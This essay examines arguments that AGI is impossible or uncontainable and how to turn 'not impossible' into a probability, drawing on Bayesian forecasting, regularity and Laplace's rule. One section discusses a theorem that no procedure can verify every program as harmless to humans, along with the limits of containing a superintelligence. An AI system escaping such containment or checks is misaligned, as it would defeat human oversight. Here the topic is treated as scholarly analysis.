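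Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes and reject them, but their reply to critics includes two counterexamples to the idea that engineering always needs a predictive model. They say that no mathematical model exists of how friction slows a car's tyres, and they liken the design of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its makers tried different designs until one worked. Yet cars stop and AlphaFold is useful. People do build machines by trial and error, even if it may be a bad way to make one that is safe in every situation.

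### The Epistemic Cannot and the Logical Cannot

Rapaport's main objection concerns the word "cannot" in the claim that people cannot model complex systems. He separates two things it could mean:

- **Epistemic Cannot:** nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- **Logical Cannot:** no such method could exist.

Only a logical impossibility supports the claim that something will never happen. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert that adequate models of complex systems are logically impossible (the "Logical Cannot") but give evidence only that we don't know how to build them (the "Epistemic Cannot"). Turing assumed that a program could solve the halting problem and derived a contradiction, which proved that no such program can exist. Landgrebe and Smith's book derives no comparable contradiction from the assumption that somebody has an adequate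 model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith instead argue that the required breakthrough would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they cite the opinion of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that it will never come. In the University at Buffalo announcement, Smith says of such a revolution in mathematics, "We are not holding our breath." That remark fits the claim that a revolution is improbable better than the claim that it is logically impossible, as a four-sided triangle is. Rapaport adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, though their descendants invented it.

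In their published reply, the two authors deny that they ever required a perfect model. They say that human mathematics is too weak to model any complex system, even a foraging parrot that masters a novel situation without trial and error. Rapaport had some basis for his reading, since he quotes the book as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that takes over complex tasks from people. The restated claim is harder to defend, because there are useful inexact models of complex systems. For example, weather forecasters model a turbulent atmosphere well enough to warn of a storm several days ahead.

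The authors also deny that technical progress will help, because technology evolves "in accordance with and not against the laws of thermodynamics". In their view, the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which almost certainly has a biological basis and can capture regularities but not irregularities.

Landgrebe and Smith's appeal to thermodynamics would make their argument as strong as a law of nature if they could name a law that an intelligent machine would break. But brains obey thermodynamics too, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that mental events are physical events in the brain. So the laws of thermodynamics evidently permit intelligent matter, and any limit must lie in what people can design.

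The claim about human mathematical capacities may be correct, but it is a conjecture about people, not a mathematical result. People have often overcome biological limits with instruments, as astronomers did with telescopes. Computers may similarly reduce any limits that the brain places on mathematicians.

Rapaport is therefore right that the book does not prove the Logical Cannot. The book argues from the lack of a known method. It gives good reasons to expect that emulating a whole brain would be extremely hard, and somebody could use it to defend a low probability of AGI by a certain date, but not the claim that AGI will never be built.

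### Novel problems and the human world

Landgrebe and Smith also make testable claims. In the same answer to critics, written after the release of ChatGPT, they say that nothing has really changed since their book. They argue that general AI must be able to respond to novel situations, whereas ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. They also say that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, is better at Go than humans but not more intelligent, because it cannot solve kinds of problems that are new to it.

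By late 2026 this no longer described the best systems. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew the three because of a sign error. In November, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Nobody knew these answers beforehand, so the training material cannot have contained them.

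A defender of the book might say that the training material covered the subject, which is true, but human mathematicians also learn from earlier mathematics. The defender might also credit the people who designed the models, as the book does when it compares a machine's creative output with Cologne Cathedral, for which its human builders were responsible. But that changes the question from what a machine can do to who deserves the praise. Anyone who dismissed every future success in this way would be making a claim that no evidence could refute.

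A better defence is that mathematics differs from the human world, because proofs follow strict rules and a program can check them. Landgrebe and Smith define AGI in terms of the problems that people face in their surroundings, and their examples of what no machine will manage include looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler wittily. AI has a less impressive record with physical tasks than in mathematics. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The mathematical results therefore refute the claim about novel problems, but they do not settle whether anybody can build AGI as Landgrebe and Smith define it.

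Current language models do bear on the premise that AGI can only be reached by emulating the human nervous system, since nobody built them that way. Rapaport quotes the book's claims that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that machines without an adequate model of conversation will miss puns and answer urgent cries for help with routine questions. Current chatbots can usually explain a pun and recognise an emergency. The two authors maintain that such systems understand nothing, but their definition of AGI allows for a machine that merely copes as well as people do, so whether a system meets it depends on performance.

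### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use a theorem to argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, and make her task as easy as they can. She has perfect data on human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so the kind of program she wants exists.

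The formal version describes each situation *s* as a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations paired with behaviours. She must find a program *A*, no longer than a given length *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

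The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Suppose that one of four possible behaviours is human-like, that *n* is 100, and that the margin is 1/*n*². Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Her method only needs a non-negligible probability of finding such a program, so it does not have to be reliable either.

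Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can perform it in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The difference matters more as situations become more complex. Going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies the time needed by eight if it grows as *n*³, but by about a thousand trillion if it grows as 2ⁿ.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string with a yes-or-no label, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this puzzle is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the puzzle's examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If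 the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise it would not. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, which is a contradiction.

The result also depends on assumptions about computation that most experts believe but nobody has proved. These assumptions are related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

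Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. They add that AGI is not inevitable.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the meaning of *D* changes during the argument. At first it stands for human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples, including the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance. A learning method might work well on human data and fail on the puzzle, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no method learns efficiently from every such distribution, a kind of result computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

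To show that the proof contains an error, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof applies equally to this task, so recognising these images should be intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. He gets the same absurd result for telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

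Human behaviour has much structure that a learning method can exploit. For instance, a record of human chess moves reflects the rules of chess. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images, and another design may suit human behaviour, since no one has proved otherwise. Guerzhoy also denies that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but her method must work on arbitrary data, which may make the task harder.

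Van Rooij and colleagues make a point that could help repair their argument. People with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so perhaps human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any others. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the steps written on the paper. If the data leave out something essential, a failure to learn may be uninteresting. For example, no machine could predict the messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key, but neither could another person. A successful repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a proof that this behaviour itself is hard to learn, and nobody has supplied either.

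In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues against the idea that producing human-level language is intractable in general. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that speak. If no physical process can do this in a feasible time, then either P = NP or something extremely improbable happened here. This is a good reason to doubt that the task is intractable for every method, but it does not address the narrower claim about learning from examples of behaviour. Evolution did not copy human behaviour from a data set, and it took billions of years across a whole planet.

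Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim to have proved that AGI by machine learning is infeasible, though he adds that he has not proved that it is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that someone who calls AGI inevitable needs evidence of a feasible way to reach it. Neither the failure of their proof nor the phrase "never say never" provides that evidence.

### A theorem about containing superintelligence

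Impossibility proofs can also support pessimism about safety. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to prove that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. Anyone who had such a procedure could run only the harmless programs.

Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and write a new program that does the following:

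1. Run *T* on *I*, sealed off so that it cannot hurt anyone.
2. When *T* has stopped, harm humans.

The new program reaches its second instruction only if *T* stops, so it is harmful exactly when *T* stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

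The proof is sound, but it shows only that every checking procedure fails on some program. It does not show that every procedure fails on the same program, let alone that people would actually build such a program. Rapaport points out that people can tell whether some programs will halt, even though no method works for all programs. Similarly, a programmer can easily verify that a program that prints the date and then stops will not hurt anyone.

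Engineers also don't have to classify every program. The theorem allows a cautious checker that approves a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, and engineers could try to design systems that pass. Computer security has worked under a similar limit since the 1980s, when Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect all computer viruses without error. Companies have since protected their computers with imperfect but useful tools.

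There may still be no superintelligence worth building that could pass such a check. Proving anything about a system that learns, writes its own programs and acts in the open world is far harder than doing so for a program that prints the date. Nobody knows how to define "harm to humans" precisely enough for a proof. These are serious reasons to doubt that people could contain a superintelligence, but they rest on the lack of a known method. Citing the theorem to argue that nobody can ever make AI safe claims a stronger kind of impossibility than the evidence supports.

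### When a theorem's assumptions stop mattering

New technology cannot overturn a theorem, but it can let people build things that the theorem's assumptions don't cover. A biological example comes from Landgrebe and Smith's discussion of impossibility, which cites the physicist Edward Purcell's scallop theorem as showing that no swimming object can make headway in a highly viscous fluid. The theorem covers only swimmers whose stroke looks the same when a film of it runs backwards, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. For something as small as a bacterium, water behaves like a very viscous fluid, yet many bacteria swim through it by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail. The theorem does not apply to them because their motion looks different in reverse.

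An AI developer may likewise be able to choose a learning method that suits human data, or a system simple enough to verify. Anyone who answers an impossibility theorem with "never say never" has to name the assumption that a future builder would drop. A sceptic who uses the theorem to rule out an AI outcome has to show that its assumptions hold for everything people might want to build, which is usually much harder than proving the theorem.

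## Turning "not impossible" into a probability

The best-known proofs that nobody can build AGI, or contain a superintelligence, do not establish those conclusions. A forecaster therefore often has to start from "nobody has shown this to be impossible". Step 3 of the "never say never" reply is the inference from there to "so it has some probability". Forecasters have good reasons to avoid a probability of exactly zero, but those reasons do not help them decide whether "some probability" means one in two or one in a trillion.

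### Why forecasters avoid zero

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Bayes' rule gives the way a credence should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence before the evidence, and P(H | E), "the probability of H given E", is the credence after it. If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against credences of exactly 0 or 1, except for claims that are true or false by logic alone. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

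Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose a person gives it one chance in a million, and astronauts then bring back samples that are a billion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds rise from about one in a million to about a thousand to one in favour, but they would have stayed at zero if the person had started at zero.

Few people who say that AI will never do something are this stubborn. Most of them would change their minds if they watched a machine do it, so their credence was never zero. Some are rounding a small probability down to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a bettor who can divide a stake into only 100 parts. This bettor cannot use bets to distinguish a contradiction from a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

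Scoring rules give forecasters another reason to avoid zero. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the result is known. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. When the event does happen, the penalties are:

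| Forecast probability | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | just under 1 |
| One in a trillion | 27.6 | just under 1 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

Forecasters minimise their expected penalty under both the Brier and logarithmic rules by reporting what they really believe, but the penalty for a false "never" is far larger under the logarithmic rule. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance but reports zero adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier penalty. The same report makes their expected logarithmic penalty infinite, and if the event happens, their average penalty over a lifetime of forecasts is infinite too. Reporting one in a trillion instead of zero keeps the penalty finite and barely changes the forecast.

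### Does everything possible have a probability above zero?

Some philosophers turn Cromwell's advice into a requirement of rationality, called regularity: if X is possible, a rational person gives X a probability above zero. This is the most exact form of step 3 of the reply. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) defends it with a betting argument. A person with zero credence in X should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay £1 if X is true, even though they cannot gain from this and might lose.

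The philosopher Alan Hájek disagrees. In his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, he points out that the requirement depends on what "possible" means. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no rule of formal logic, but anyone who understands it can know that it is false, so a credence of zero seems fine. There could also have been no thinking beings, but no thinking being needs to leave room for the possibility that there are none. Hájek finds regularity most plausible for "live" possibilities, roughly those that a person is not certain are false. These are close to the epistemic possibilities that the "never say never" reply relies on.

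He argues that even this version fails. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land on any point of a line from 0 to 1. If every point had the same positive probability, however small, enough points together would have a probability above 1. So each point must have probability zero, although the dart will certainly land on one of them.

Defenders of regularity answer with infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek describes the result as an "arms race" in which the defenders add more numbers and their opponents respond with more possibilities. Alexander Pruss has proved that the opponents can always add enough possibilities to outnumber the available probabilities. The defenders could choose new numbers for each problem, but Hájek objects that the standard axioms of probability fix the range of numbers in advance.

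He also objects that a rational person may have no credence at all in some live possibilities. Several philosophers think that people making a free choice cannot assign probabilities to what they will choose, even if onlookers can. On this view, the head of an AI company who is deciding whether to build a system cannot assign a probability to the company building it, but an outside forecaster may be able to.

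A possibility with zero probability can still matter. Suppose someone offers a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½. Its expected value is zero, the same as having no ticket. But the ticket can't leave its holder worse off and might make them rich, so Hájek thinks it is better to have it. He argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity conflicts with the standard Bayesian theory of rational action and is not a norm of rationality.

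If Hájek is right, step 3 does not hold in general. But his dart example depends on there being infinitely many possibilities, and most forecasts about AI answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a machine will pass a certain test by 2050. Giving such an event a small positive probability has no drawback for a forecaster.

Regularity is also easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who is 99.9% sure that one particular sentence rules the universe would satisfy it, while a person who gives that idea no chance would not. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at one in a trillion, roughly the chance of tossing forty heads in a row, also satisfies it.

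### The chance that an argument is wrong

People can get a more useful number by asking how reliable the case for impossibility is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that an expert's argument never gives the probability of an outcome outright. It gives the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write X for the outcome and A for "the argument is sound". Then

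P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its reasoning looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did occur, the report's reasoning would probably turn out to have been flawed.

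An argument that X is impossible is the case where P(X | A) = 0. The first half of the formula vanishes, which leaves

P(X) = P(X | not A) × P(not A)

One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often published arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal. Many of these errors are harmless, but serious flaws do not always lead to a retraction.

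An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

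This division is useful for impossibility arguments about AI because people tend to check the calculations and then trust the conclusion. Guerzhoy, for example, objected to van Rooij and colleagues' model, not their calculations.

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an extreme example from an online debate about creationism. Someone calculated that the chance of a living cell assembling itself at random was 1 in 10 to the power of 4,478,296, and concluded that God had almost certainly made it. Alexander accepts that the arithmetic may be right, but the figure applies only if the parts came together purely by chance, so it is almost no evidence about whether life could have begun in some other natural way.

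### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was then about to start operating. Some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists' general answer to fears about accelerators was that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the moon and stars are still there.

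An earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States, shows how such reassurances can fail. Critics worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A 1999 study put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument relied on about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far above the risk it reported.

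Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the study. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and got a lower figure, less than one in a trillion per year, but by then the accelerator had been running for five years.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the new collider would not be dangerous, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano published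 no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and objects that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the safety case would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the report.

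Their case is weakest on the value of P(X | not A), which they admit is the hardest part of the formula to estimate and one that people have very little idea about. A flawed safety argument only leaves people with the estimate they would have made without it, and a physicist could reasonably have put the chance that an accelerator would destroy the planet well below 0.15% before reading any safety report. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, but this does not settle the dispute, because a risk of one in ten million would almost certainly have led to the same result.

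Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer, but it relies on evidence about mechanisms, because the formula alone gives no reason to treat dropping a pencil differently from running a collider.

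An estimate close to zero can be far too low but only slightly too high. This answers a further objection, that a mistake in an argument could just as easily mean the true probability is lower than the estimate. Alexander adds an exception. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works should not raise it, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else.

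### The number the reply leaves out

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose that a philosopher offers an argument that AI can never do X, and a reader thinks it 90% likely to be sound. If the reader would otherwise give X a 50% chance, then X gets 10% × 50% = 5%. If the reader is 99.9% sure of the argument, X gets 0.05%. The second number in the calculation matters just as much as the first:

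| Chance that the argument is sound | X has a 50% chance otherwise | X has a 5% chance otherwise | X has a 0.1% chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

The largest entry is 50,000 times the smallest, and "never say never" is equally true of all of them. People who use this reply point out that the impossibility argument might be wrong, so P(not A) is above zero. They usually don't say how far above zero it is, and they never give a value for P(X | not A), because the unpredictability of technology is no reason to prefer 50% to 0.1%.

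That number has to come from evidence about X itself, such as a working prototype, a physical process that already does something similar, or steady improvement in machines that do part of the job. How the argument failed also matters. If somebody refuted it by building a machine that does X, the probability of X is 100%. If the problem was an algebra mistake that another mathematician may soon fix, finding the mistake should change few people's minds about X.

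The formula can also help sceptics. When A is an argument that X is impossible, P(X) cannot be higher than P(not A), so a reader who thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound must keep X at or below 10%. A second, independent argument that is also 90% likely to be sound lowers this ceiling to 1%, the chance that both fail. But arguments against AGI are often not independent. Many of those that Guerzhoy sorted share a claim about learning, so they all fail if that claim is false.

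### "Given enough time"

P(X | not A) also depends on the horizon. People sometimes defend the reply by saying that anything possible will happen eventually, given enough time. Whether this is true depends on the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event happens within t years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

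A hazard of 0.1% a year seems negligible, but it gives about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a millennium, and the total approaches certainty as time goes on. Now suppose that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year but shrinks steadily, by a factor of e (about 2.72) each century. Adding up the hazard over the whole of the future then gives only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the chance that the event ever happens is

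1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

| Horizon | Constant hazard | Shrinking hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| For ever | 100% | 9.5% |

In the second case, the event is possible every year but will probably never happen. The "given enough time" argument therefore holds only if the hazard does not shrink too fast. It might shrink because researchers try the promising ideas first, or because they lose interest, as engineers did with steam. It might also grow, since better instruments can make a neglected project easy, as Bostrom argues.

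Research may also stop before X happens. If X has a 0.1% chance each year, and there is also a 0.1% chance each year that research stops for good, then X has only about a 50% chance of ever happening. These differences hardly matter over the next ten or twenty years, because both columns of the table begin with the same hazard, but they matter a great deal for claims that X will "never" happen or will happen "some day".

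### Laplace's rule

Usually nobody knows the hazard rate, but everybody knows that X has not happened so far. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn such a record into a probability, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to an outcome that has been absent for n years, his method assumes that X has the same unknown chance p each year, and that before the first year every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n years without X is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p:

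∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m years without X is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that X stays absent for m more years, given that it has been absent for n:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

So the chance that X happens within the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1)

If X has been absent for 64 years, Laplace's rule gives it a 20% chance of appearing in the next 16 years, 50% in the next 65, and 99% in the next 6,400 or so. The probability tends to 1 as the period lengthens. This holds for anything that has never happened, including telepathy and communication with the dead.

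The rule does lower the yearly chance with each failure, to 1/(n + 2) after n years. But the chance falls so slowly that the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, unlike the sum of the shrinking hazards in the table.

The certainty comes from assuming at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. That assumption gives p = 0, which means "impossible", a probability of zero, just as Hájek's dart has zero probability of landing on any particular point. Every other value of p makes X certain in the long run, so anyone who starts this way has already assumed that X will happen some day and cannot then present it as a finding.

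The result changes completely if "impossible" gets some weight at the start. Give it 10%, and spread the other 90% evenly over p as before. After 64 years without X, Bayes' rule raises the probability that X is impossible to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/65) ≈ 88%

The chance that X ever happens is now about 12% instead of 100%. Both calculations use the same 64 years of evidence, so the difference comes entirely from what each person assumed before the first year. As Popper argued, no number of years without X can verify that X will never happen. But those years can make "never" much more probable for someone who gave it some probability at the start.

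### A historical attempt to forecast AGI this way

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and was told each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asked what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

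Laplace's rule gives the 20% already calculated, but Davidson thought this was too high. The rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Its results also depend on how time is divided into attempts. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance for the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

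He therefore replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" chosen by looking at comparable projects, such as other ambitious technologies that scientists have deliberately tried to build. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure becomes

m/(N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred values of N between 100 and 1,000. His central choice, 300, gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. He got higher figures when he counted researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, because both were growing quickly. He combined these approaches, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

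Past failures to build AGI had surprisingly little effect on these figures. With N = 300, someone who began with a 20% credence that AGI was impossible should have raised it only to 23% by 2020, since nobody expected such a hard project to succeed quickly. To justify a very low probability, sceptics therefore needed a reason to think, before the work began, that it would take many centuries, because decades of failed attempts were not enough evidence.

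In 2022 the research group Epoch AI published a visual guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. A reader objected that a "first trial" for AGI is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson responds to this sort of criticism by saying that the trials are a convenience and that the important thing is how a person spreads their credence over the total effort AGI might need. He says other ways of doing this give similar results if they start from similar judgments. That seems right, but the judgments are subjective, as he says himself, and they largely determine the resulting probability.

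The method also deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, because Davidson wanted a starting point that other evidence could change. He noted that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 by looking at the technology of 2021 should lower the estimate from 8% to 4.6%. By late 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, so a forecaster who relied only on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020 would have been ignoring most of the relevant evidence.

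### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Uncertainty can lead people to assign a low probability as well as a high one. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a blog post by Alexander, describes an argument that goes from complete uncertainty to "Therefore, it'll be fine." He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy and accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He called human extinction only "a distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine.

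Alexander replies with a story in which astronomers see an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching the Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but it would be odd to conclude that there is nothing to worry about. It would not help to list a hundred things the aliens might want, one of which is killing everybody, and put the danger at 1%. The items are not equally likely, and a more inventive person could make the danger look smaller just by making the list longer.

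Past cases don't settle the probability either. Someone could say that about a hundred major inventions have failed to wipe out humanity, so the danger from a new one is close to 0%. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a danger close to 100%. Anyone who uses either comparison has to argue why AI belongs in that group and not the other.

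A better reading of Cowen's column is that long chains of reasoning about an unpredictable future are unreliable, and that societies which went ahead with new technologies have mostly been glad they did. This argument from experience could support a low probability of disaster. But it depends on AI resembling fire and printing, so Cowen would have to know something about AI's effects after all.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar problem. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% probability. But a person who knows nothing about a ball hidden in a box cannot give 50% to each of the statements that it is entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green, because at most one is true and the probabilities would add up to 150%. Knowing nothing is not enough to determine a probability, because someone must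 also decide how to divide up the possibilities. Alexander finds the same weakness in the list of alien motives.

People make the same mistake when they use "never say never" to suggest a substantial probability. Anyone who says "nobody knows, so AI will be fine" is inferring a probability from a lack of information, and so is anyone who says that AI may well destroy us, or may well cure every disease, because nobody knows. Alexander said that anybody who departs from 50% needs a specific case, so his own 33% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI needs one as much as Cowen's does.

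### Ranges instead of single numbers

One response is to allow a range of probabilities instead of requiring a single number. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no particular credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems right. Many philosophers think that a rational person may have an imprecise credence here, such as "between 10% and 80%". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a person would pay less to buy a bet than they would charge to sell it.

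Ranges suit forecasts about AI because the inputs are uncertain. Suppose a reader thinks an impossibility argument has a 5% to 20% chance of being unsound, and that X would have a 10% to 60% chance if it were. The probability of X is then between 0.5% and 12%. This range is wide, but it excludes both "practically impossible" and "more likely than not", and critics can see which input they would have to dispute. Rough figures are normal in risk assessment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned NASA before its fatal launch in 1986. Decision-makers often have to choose using only imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgment.

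The philosopher Adam Elga argues that perfectly rational people would nevertheless have sharp credences, meaning single numbers. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose that somebody offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A person who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so a person who wants money and knows that both offers are coming should not refuse both. Nobody with a sharp credence would refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, so at least one is always attractive. But somebody whose credence runs from 10% to 80% has no definite reason to take either bet, and on many accounts of imprecise credences is allowed to refuse both and forgo a guaranteed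 $5.

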